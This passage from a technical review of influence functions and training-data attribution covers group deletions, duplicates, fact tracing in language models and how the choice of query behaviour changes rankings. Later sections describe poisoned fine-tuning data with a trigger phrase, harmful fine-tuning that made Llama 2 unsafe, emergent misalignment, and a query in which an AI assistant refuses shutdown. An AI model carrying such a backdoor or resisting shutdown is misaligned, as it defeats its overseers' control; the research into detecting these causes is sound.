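| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The prediction is accurate while the model has barely learned the email, but it is almost zero once the model has memorised it, because slightly reducing the email's weight would then only slow the learning a little and the coefficient would still end up close to 1. MAGIC's high LDS doesn't rule out this failure. Ilyas and Engstrom used test examples as queries and removed training data at random, so they didn't specifically test whether the scores can identify the source of a memorised item.

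## Do scores for single examples add up to the effect of removing many?

People rarely want to delete a single training example. A publisher may want its whole archive removed, a developer may wonder how a model would behave without a certain topic, and someone cleaning a data set may delete the hundred worst-scored examples at once. The influence formula estimates the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores. In convex models, these sums often rank groups well but understate their effects. When the examples in a group duplicate one another, the sum can miss almost the entire effect.

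### Where the missing half goes

In the earlier example, the fitted mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. Removing both the 3 and the 10 leaves a mean of 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The influence function predicts a shift of +0.25 for deleting the 3 and −1.5 for deleting the 10. These add up to −1.25, half the true shift.

The true shift is twice the sum of the predictions because the formula uses the curvature of the total loss on all four numbers. Each number contributes equally to that curvature, so removing two of them halves it and doubles how far the fit moves. For a mean, the true shift always equals the sum of the predictions divided by the fraction of the data that remains, which is 0.5 here.

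Correcting each prediction for the example's own leverage fixes only part of the shortfall. The exact leave-one-out shifts are +0.33 and −2, which add up to −1.67. The rest comes from an interaction between the two deletions. Deleting only the 3 raises the mean, because 3 is below the original mean of 4. But once the 10 is gone, the mean is 2 and deleting the 3 lowers it by 0.5, so no fixed score for the 3 can be right in both cases.

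### Copies

Interactions are strongest when examples are redundant. Suppose the earlier spam filter, with one coefficient per word, is trained on data where one word appears only in a few identical spam emails, and those emails contain no other words. The filter minimises half the squared error on each email, with a target of 1, plus a penalty of 0.05 times the squared coefficient. With $c$ copies of the email, the word's coefficient is $c/(c+0.1)$.

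| Copies | Coefficient | True drop if one copy is deleted | Predicted drops for all copies, added up | True drop if all copies are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

With two copies, deleting either one changes little, but deleting both removes everything the filter learned about the word. As with the fifty copies of a news article, the content can be important even if each copy has a low score. Adding up the scores of all the copies still underestimates the effect of deleting them together. For fifty copies, the sum is about a five-hundredth of the true effect.

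Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. If each of $c$ copies has leverage $h$, deleting all of them has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. This is always more than $c$, and it grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1.

Adding up single effects can also overstate the effect of removing the examples together. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned two facts, each from a different document. Deleting either document, or both, leaves the model unable to answer. The sum of the two single effects is therefore twice the effect of deleting both.

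### Large groups in convex models

Even so, summed scores can work surprisingly well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained regularised logistic regressions on five data sets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. To make the task hard, they chose groups likely to change the model a lot, such as examples with similar features or with large scores for the same query. They then removed each group and retrained the model.

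The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The range of group sizes may have raised the correlations, because a group with a hundred times as many examples will often have larger predicted and actual effects. The predictions were often far too small. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the query's loss. For these groups, the straight-line approximation of the loss can exaggerate the improvement, as it did when deleting the 10 helped the query at 2.

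Koh and colleagues could explain this success only in special cases. They used the Newton step, which accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed and was close to the true effect in most of their experiments. If a group consists of copies of one example, the Newton estimate of its effect on a prediction lies between the summed scores and $1 + \sigma/\lambda$ times that sum, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. Strong regularisation keeps this range narrow, but the range was wide in their experiments, so the theory was consistent with much lower correlations than they found.

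They also constructed data on which the summed scores and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. In another constructed case, each group consisted of copies of one example. Every sum was too small, but by such different factors that the sums ranked the groups poorly. The factor is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, as in the spam table.

The correlations remained strong for groups that arose naturally. Koh and colleagues grouped a data set of 392,702 sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them and summed the scores in each group. The Spearman correlation between these sums and the effects measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. Summed scores can therefore help a developer compare contributors to a regularised linear model, but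 they don't reliably estimate how much the model would change without a contributor's examples.

### Adding a second-order term

Accounting for how the curvature changes when the group is removed can improve the sum. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) derived such a correction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, and their formula also rescales the weights of the remaining examples. In the four-number example, this divides the sum by 0.5 and gives exactly −2.5, because every number contributes the same curvature.

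The experiments used logistic regression and removed groups containing 1.6 to 60 per cent of the training data. On MNIST, the second-order term improved the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 55 per cent for groups containing half the data. It made little difference for small random groups, but it helped for small groups from a single class because similar examples push the parameters in the same direction.

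The correction is too weak for heavily duplicated data. For identical copies in linear regression, the sum needs to be multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-ch} = 1 + ch + (ch)^2 + \dots$$

The ordinary formula keeps only the 1, and a second-order formula keeps $1 + ch$. Since $ch$ is below 1, the correction less than doubles the sum. For the fifty emails, it would raise the predicted drop from 0.002 to 0.004, but the true drop is 0.998.

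Basu and colleagues also tried a neural network with two hidden layers. Both formulas underestimated the effects, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues varied the percentage of examples they removed from a multilayer perceptron's training data. The linearisation error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply as they removed more. The linearisation error they had found to be small for single deletions is therefore not small for large groups, even if the target is the PBRF instead of retraining.

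That error may affect the size of the predictions more than their order. *Groups Don't Move as One* compared summed scores with the PBRF for random groups and found that the sums already ranked the groups accurately. The paper then rescaled each group's sum using that group's own curvature, and measured the match with $R^2$, which, unlike a correlation, also penalises predictions of the wrong size. Rescaling improved $R^2$ for all three models tested. Splitting each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and rescaling each cluster separately raised the median $R^2$ further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression that lost 30 per cent of its data, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 that lost 1 per cent.

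In one MNIST group, the two clusters had opposite effects on the network's loss for several digits. Large opposing effects can cancel out in a sum, so a total near zero doesn't necessarily mean that no example in the group mattered much.

### The top hundred may be the wrong hundred

Users who want to find the group of examples whose removal would have the largest effect usually take the examples with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can pick the wrong group in linear regression, even when the effect of removing each single example is computed exactly.

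Suppose deleting either of two unrelated emails lowers the filter's output for a query by 0.1, and deleting both lowers it by 0.2. The query also contains the word from the two identical emails, and deleting either of those alone lowers the output by 0.043. Someone choosing two emails to delete based on their individual effects would pick the unrelated pair and lower the output by 0.2, but deleting the two copies would lower it by 0.952.

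Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which deleting the two highest-scoring examples changes the model less than deleting one of them. Removing the first example changes the fit so much that removing the second counteracts the effect of the first removal.

Recalculating the scores after each deletion helps with this second failure. In the four-number example, the original scores show a user trying to lower the mean that only deleting the 10 helps. After refitting without the 10, the user sees that deleting the 3 now helps too, and so finds the best pair. But this method still misses the identical emails, because neither copy looks important enough to delete first.

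In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small MNIST network, choosing examples one at a time in this way found groups with larger average effects than a single ranking did, at every group size. This requires refitting the model after each choice, though Hu and colleagues used an approximation that needed less computation for the network. They also question the LDS, because a method could score well on it by fitting the assumption that effects add up.

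Such failures also occur in natural data sets. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) gives examples in which dropping a small fraction of the data changes an analyst's conclusion, but the approximations fail to detect this.

### Interactions in the query's loss

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the formula. They leave the predicted parameter shift $\delta_S$ for a group $S$ as it is, and replace the straight-line approximation of the query's loss with a quadratic one:

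$$\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top \delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^\top\, \nabla^2 L(q, \hat\theta)\, \delta_S$$

Because $\delta_S$ is a sum over the group, the second term is a sum over pairs of examples. A pair adds to the term when both examples shift the parameters in ways that affect the query similarly. In binary logistic regression, two examples with similar features interact positively if they have the same label and negatively if they don't.

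They tested the formula on six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, using groups of similar examples. For each group, they retrained from scratch and measured the change in average loss on held-out data. The new formula had the highest Spearman correlation in all six settings, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary sum. Adding the earlier second-order correction for the parameters either made little difference or made the results much worse.

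The choice of target probably helped. A well-trained model's average held-out loss is often near a minimum, where its gradient is small and its curvature matters more. But for a single query with a large gradient, the quadratic term may add little. When the 3 and the 10 are removed, the loss on a query at 10 rises by 18.1. The ordinary formula predicts only 7.5 and the corrected one 8.3, because both use a parameter shift half the true size. For the same reason, the correction barely changes the prediction for the fifty identical emails.

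Accounting for similarity between examples is more useful for choosing data to add. Summed scores tend to overstate the benefit of adding similar examples, just as they tend to understate the effect of removing them. Heo and colleagues built a selection method that lowers an example's priority if it resembles those already chosen. They used it to pick 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The average result over the tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random examples and 57.3 for the examples with the best individual scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 19 per cent correctly when trained on the examples with the best individual scores and 47 per cent when trained on random ones.

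Tailor and colleagues also favour variety by preferring examples that reduce the uncertainty left by those already selected. This suits someone building a small training set, but it poorly suits a publisher who wants every copy of an article removed, because the method tends to skip the second copy once it has selected the first.

### Learning the interactions by retraining

A datamodel predicts how a model will behave from a list of the data it was trained on. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fit tensor network datamodels without using influence functions. They divide the training data into groups and train a separate model on each of many combinations of groups.

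A linear datamodel gives each group a fixed contribution and adds them up, as summing influence scores does. But it is fitted to the results of actual retraining, so it shows how well an additive prediction can work without errors from the influence formula. The tensor versions instead combine products of terms, one for each group, so a group's contribution can depend on which others are present.

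The main test used 24 groups and small transformers that had to do three arithmetic steps in a row. Several groups taught the same step, which made them redundant, while groups that taught different steps were useful only together. The last column gives the error in predicting the effect of removing all the groups that teach one step.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 combinations | Prediction error, 1,024 combinations | Error for joint removal |
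|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of training runs barely helped the linear datamodel, so its main problem was the assumption that effects add up. Adding pairwise interactions wasn't enough either, because when three groups are interchangeable, harm appears only if all three are removed.

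Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller on other tasks. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, a single tensor datamodel had an $R^2$ of 0.668 on new combinations, against 0.579 for the linear one. On a news classification task, the best tensor datamodel was only slightly better than the linear one with 128 training runs, and simpler nonlinear datamodels did better over the full range of budgets.

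The method can estimate the effect of removing a whole source if the user defines the sources in advance and has the compute for hundreds of training runs, but it can't search millions of individual documents for those with a large combined effect.

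## Do the scores find the text responsible for what a language model says?

Influence scores can rank millions of passages by their estimated effect on a single output, so researchers use them to look for where a language model learned to say something. The top-ranked text is usually related to the output, but it often doesn't state the fact the model produced, and keyword search is better at finding text that does. Experiments that remove text and retrain suggest that some passages that don't state the fact still affect what a model learns. Most of these experiments used small models, and they removed passages in groups rather than one at a time.

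### Scores for models with billions of parameters

Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For their main results, they searched at least 10 million passages per query, a fraction of the training data. They didn't retrain any of the models, and they compared scores with the PBRF only for the smallest. For the other three, the main evidence that the scores work is that the top passages look plausible.

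The top passages changed with model size. One query was an arithmetic problem about how many clips a girl had sold to her friends. A high-scoring passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator, while one for the largest model was an explanation that adds up and averages numbers of friends. In another query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. The smallest model's top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, while the largest model's included a science-fiction scene in which a computer is reluctant to part from its human crew. English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries in the smallest model, but had more in the larger models.

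Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also take the science-fiction results as a sign that the assistant was imitating characters from its training data, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning.

However, they usually left out passages that got nearly all of their influence from a handful of words, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether these scores were errors or real effects. Leaving these passages out makes the lists easier to interpret, but it also means that the relevance of the remaining passages is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate.

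A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. They infer that the model learned these outputs from many passages. Low scores alone can't establish this, since each of fifty copies of one article would also have a low score. But Grosse and colleagues also looked for copied sentences and found no clear cases apart from famous passages and queries designed to trigger memorisation.

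Six famous passages served as queries to check that the scores could detect copying at all. The top results always contained the passage. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, though, the highest score was only 0.009, so one more copy would raise the line's probability by about 1 per cent. Such small scores are expected for text that a model has memorised. The copies still ranked first because everything else scored even lower, so here the ranking is informative but the size of the scores is not.

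In another experiment, Grosse and colleagues scored made-up training sentences against the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as Pfaff's name came last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence had no further effect, so the remaining influence came from the name rather than the fact. They stress that this result describes influence functions, and that full training might still teach a model to use a fact in both directions.

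### Stating a fact and changing an output

The sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the whole fact but gets a low score. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "responsible" means.

Some users want text that states what the model said, for example to check whether it is true, while others want text that changed what the model says. A text can do either without doing the other. If a thousand web pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, deleting one of them from the training data probably wouldn't change what the model says. A page of Polish train times doesn't mention capitals, but it could make a model more likely to produce "Warsaw" after a question about Poland.

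In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for finding text that states a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts they state. They kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, a method had to pick the sentences that state it from a pool that also contained a few hundred distractors.

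Influence functions took too much computation, so the researchers tested TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints. They also tested a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

They measured success with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the first correct sentence is at the top of the list, 0.5 if second, 0.25 if fourth, and so on, and the MRR is the average over queries. BM25 reached 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from before it.

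The higher TracIn figure is odd because the model couldn't yet answer the questions at those earlier checkpoints. TracIn also did best with only the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. Both results suggest that much of its success came from matching similar wording rather than detecting what the model had learned.

### Why keyword search does well

Wikipedia sentences that state a fact usually contain the same names as a question about it, which favours BM25. Akyürek and colleagues removed this advantage in a second data set with 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations had several wordings. On this data set, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1 and more than 99 per cent of its top ten sentences were correct, compared with 0.88 and 52 per cent for BM25.

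*FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25 does much worse after paraphrasing. BM25 can give a high rank to a sentence that contradicts the query, because it only counts shared words. But TracIn has a similar weakness, since it tends to retrieve sentences in which the model had to fill in the same missing word.

Unlike the real facts, the made-up ones also could not have appeared in mT5's pretraining data, which included Wikipedia. If a model has largely learned a fact, a sentence that states it has a small loss and a small gradient, which leaves little for a gradient-based method to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. Influence scores are close to zero for memorised examples for the same reason.

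Word order may also contribute. BM25 ignores it, so it finds a sentence about Zorald Pfaff whatever order the words are in, while an influence score depends on which words the model had to predict from which others.

### TrackStar: testing both meanings at once

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested both kinds of responsibility on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses gradients, corrects them for curvature, scales each to unit length and then compares them. They could score all 365 million web passages in the model's training data, and they used 5,415 facts as queries.

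To test whether a passage changes the output, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the average rise over each method's top ten passages, in percentage points. Gecko is a model that compares the meaning of texts.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Rise, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, web passages | Rise, web passages |
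|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability more. They even raised it more than sentences that the data set labels as stating the fact did, although those labels were compiled automatically and some are wrong.

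However, the test of influence favours gradient-based methods. As with TracIn, the effect of one small step depends on the dot product of the passage's and the query's gradients, so a method that looks for similar gradients selects for almost exactly what the test measures. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may have no further effect, so the small rise from the labelled sentences doesn't show that such sentences were unimportant when the model learned the fact.

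The results also depended heavily on scaling gradients to unit length and using the curvature matrix. Without these steps, the MRR on the web passages fell to 0.003 and the average rise fell to 0.04 points. Long, irrelevant passages then tended to rank first because they have large gradients. Small tests can hide such problems. Chang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.401 for TRAK with 300 distractors per query, roughly the setting in which *TRAK* (2023) evaluates its own method, but only 0.001 among all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

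Many of TrackStar's top passages had an understandable connection with the answer even when they didn't state it. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an academic called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may simply have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results looked like noise, such as a podcast announcement for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

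The 8-billion-parameter model also got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. For these facts, Chang and colleagues' main tests still measured whether the scores found text behind the correct answer, which the model had not given. When they searched for the source of the wrong answers instead, 28.5 per cent had a supporting passage in the top ten. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the data set had "comedian".

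As the models grew and training went on, TrackStar retrieved more text that states the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on such text.

### Does losing to keyword search count against the scores?

For a user who wants to verify a claim, it does. BM25 takes far less computation and finds supporting text more often.

Comparing influence scores with BM25 doesn't show much about whether the scores identify causes, because BM25 can't identify causes itself. It would return the same list for a model with random parameters, or for one that wasn't trained on the text. A journalist who uses BM25 to find an article containing the model's claim has shown that the article could be the source, but not that the model would have answered differently without the article in its training data.

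A high-ranked passage that doesn't state the fact may be a subtle cause, or its ranking could be an error, as the podcast announcement's may be. The way to find out is to remove the passage and retrain the model.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, drew a broader conclusion from text that doesn't contain the answer. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

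The 500 highest-scoring documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. They contained the answer to 7.4 per cent of the mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one. The top documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulas for computing a slope.

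A document's score for one slope question also predicted its score for another with different numbers, whereas scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. To rule out similar wording as the cause, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation. They conclude that the models answer these questions using procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving stored answers.

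The answers may also be missing because of saturation. A large model can predict the end of "3 × 7 = 21" almost perfectly, so that line adds almost nothing to a document's gradient. The document would get a low score even if the model had memorised the sum. The documents about slopes are better evidence because they show what does score highly, not just what doesn't.

Ruis and colleagues couldn't retrain their models from scratch, but they did test the scores on fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing documents according to their scores lowered accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension significantly more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity. This result supports using the scores to choose groups of fine-tuning documents, but the claim about procedures is about pretraining.

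### When the cause is known

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that the answer is mostly no. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They then tested whether influence scores identified training examples of the right category.

In one test, fine-tuning on harmless examples left Llama 2 almost as safe as before, with harmful answers to 0.48 per cent of harmful requests. With a few harmful instructions and answers added to the fine-tuning data, the rate rose to about 90 per cent, so the harmful examples as a group had clearly changed the model.

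Li and colleagues used harmful answers as queries and checked whether the top-scoring training example was also harmful. When half the training data was harmful, the top example was harmful for more than 90 per cent of the queries to Llama 2. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, the rate fell to 0.3 per cent for LiSSA and 7.3 per cent for DataInf, another approximation of the influence formula. Comparing the model's internal representations of the query and each training example found a harmful example 97.7 per cent of the time. DataInf's top result for instructions on insider trading was advice on recycling paper.

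This failure is more serious than losing to BM25, because the experiment establishes what caused the behaviour. Redundancy could explain part of the failure, since deleting any one of 20 similar examples may change little, and noise could then determine the ranking. But a developer using the scores to find out why the model had become unsafe would still have started with the recycling tips.

The same methods worked on simple arithmetic problems, where they found training examples of the right type at least 94 per cent of the time. Their formula leaves out the scaling to unit length that made such a difference for TrackStar, so other versions of the scores might have done better.

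The success of comparing representations does not show that this method detects causes, because two sets of instructions for crimes would have similar representations even if the model had never trained on one of them.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters needn't change a model's behaviour. The influence score does convert the change in parameters into a change in the query's loss, but a change in loss may not alter the text the model generates.

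### Training models with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that applies to pretraining. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is small by current standards. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, either a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove every sentence that has it from the training data.
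2. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
3. Score a sample of the full model's training sentences for those queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Each query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much higher they scored for the correct sentence than for the incorrect one. The table shows the best result from three ways of computing the scores, for the models trained on the most data.

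| Property | Example | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| Limits on moving question words | "Which girls ran?" | at most 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | at most 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
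| Facts, Common Corpus (openly licensed text) | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | at most 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | at most 26% | worse |

Even the lowest figures are far better than chance. If 1,000 of the 5 million sampled sentences had the property, a random choice would be right 0.02 per cent of the time.

BM25's poor result for facts doesn't contradict the earlier studies. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out every word except the two countries, so BM25 only searches for "France". It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Most users would have to search that way, because they have only one output and no incorrect version to compare it with. Without the incorrect sentence, influence scores worked about as well for facts and for two of the constructions, but not for reflexives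 or for words that need a negative.

K-FAC gave the best results for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

The sentences without the property were often related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "himself" with "boy". For facts, 66 per cent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten from the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent named both. Some of the top ten were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the scaling to unit length, because it gives a single name more weight in a short text.

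The experiment doesn't establish that the one-entity sentences are errors. For any entity with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed the sentences that named only that entity. Those sentences were therefore part of the data whose removal made the model lose the fact, yet they counted as misses when they appeared in the top ten. The retraining can't show which of the removed sentences mattered.

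The accuracy figures also imply that the model without the sentences was still right about more than half of the facts that the full model got right. Models can evidently choose the right answer from other clues, such as how common a name is.

The missing sentences may not explain every lost fact. On Wikipedia, 261 facts went from right to wrong when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points over 3,221 facts, so roughly 160 others must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but they trained each model with only one random seed, and training noise could produce changes in both directions. Some facts in the test may therefore have no clearly responsible sentences to find.

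The test labels sentences by whether they have a property and doesn't measure how much each one affected the model, so a score could accurately reflect a sentence's effect and still count as a miss.

### High-scoring sentences without the property

In retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues, removing the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that lacked a grammatical construction lowered accuracy on that construction by 3.2 to 44.4 points more than removing random ones did.

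Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that BM25 had chosen for their similarity to the queries. This did less damage, so shared words alone don't explain the result. The result was also specific to the grammar being tested. Removing the set for one construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on others by only 0.3.

The high-scoring sentences often had part of the construction's structure. One set of queries tested whether a model can match a reflexive with the right noun when a relative clause comes in between, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One high-scoring sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive but no relative clause. For the 11 constructions where the comparison was possible, high-scoring sentences met such structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as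 random sentences did.

More surprisingly, removing these sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that did have the construction. Dai and colleagues could test this for only five constructions, because the others had too few examples. The comparison is also uneven, since they chose the 60,000 at random rather than by score and left the other sentences with the construction in the training data.

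The largest drops were generally on constructions that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The queries and test sentences came from the same templates, so removing high-scoring text may partly have changed the models' preferences for those templates rather than their grasp of the grammar.

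Even so, the results make it harder to dismiss a high-scoring sentence just because it lacks the property a user is looking for. A comparable test for facts would remove the high-scoring sentences that name only one of the fact's two entities, keep those that name both, and check whether the model still gets the fact right.

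## Which question does each practical use ask, and do the scores answer it?

A person checking labels, a developer pruning a data set and a photographer seeking payment all ask about influence, but they need to know different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* divides an influence question into three parts, which are the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process. For an ordinary influence score, these are the query's loss, a tiny change in one example's weight and a move to a nearby minimum. This is close enough to what the user wants to know for some uses, but for others even a perfectly accurate score would answer the wrong question.

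### How much the ranking depends on the question

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* tested how much each part of the question matters, using logistic regression on FashionMNIST. For each of 1,000 queries, it ranked 1,000 training images by influence, changed one part of the question and ranked them again. The table compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column gives the results of the same test for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

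| Part altered | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the strongest rival class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw output for the correct class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change | Deletion and a very small increase in weight | 0.98 | – |
| Change | Deletion and a larger increase in weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
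| Process | One gradient step and five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian formula | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Changing any one part can reorder the examples, but not every change does. The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because one always rises when the other falls. The raw output can give a different ranking. Suppose a classifier's outputs are 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and deleting an example changes them to 3 and 2.5. The output for "dog" has risen, but its probability has fallen from 73 to 62 per cent. Someone measuring the raw output would conclude that the deletion helped the model recognise the dog, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the loss.

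### When the query's loss is the wrong behaviour

The loss is a poor summary when the user cares about only part of an output. In another test, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation followed by a one-letter answer. In 500 of them the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. The paper tried to find each kind of error with four gradient-based methods, including TracIn and TRAK. It graded the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the bad examples come first and about 0.1 here if the order is random.

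Methods that measured the model's preference for the answer letter found the wrong answers, with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, but did hardly better than chance when they measured the loss on the explanation. The explanation's loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations. Plain gradient similarity reached 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer's lead over the strongest alternative. A long explanation hides a wrong answer when the loss is averaged over the whole response. If the explanation has 49 words, the answer letter gets only a fiftieth of the weight.

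A harder test used 500 poisoned examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer if a certain phrase appeared in one kind of exercise. Another 500 examples had the phrase in a different kind of exercise, with the right answer. The attack worked 81 per cent of the time. TracIn found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.87 when it measured the answer letter, and 0.48 when it measured the loss on the whole response. Deleting the top tenth of the answer-letter ranking and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 5 per cent, about the same as deleting every poisoned example.

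Even when they measured the right behaviour, the answer letter, the other three methods found few of the poisoned examples, and deleting the examples they picked left the attack nearly as successful as before. Neither test on Qwen3-8B included influence functions with EK-FAC or LiSSA, so the tests are evidence about the choice of behaviour but not about how well those scores work.

Sometimes no single output captures the behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer wants to know which data caused this general change in the model, rather than which data made one malicious reply more likely.

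In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model recommends a weapon to someone who wants revenge. The reply also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Influence scores for this reply pointed to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

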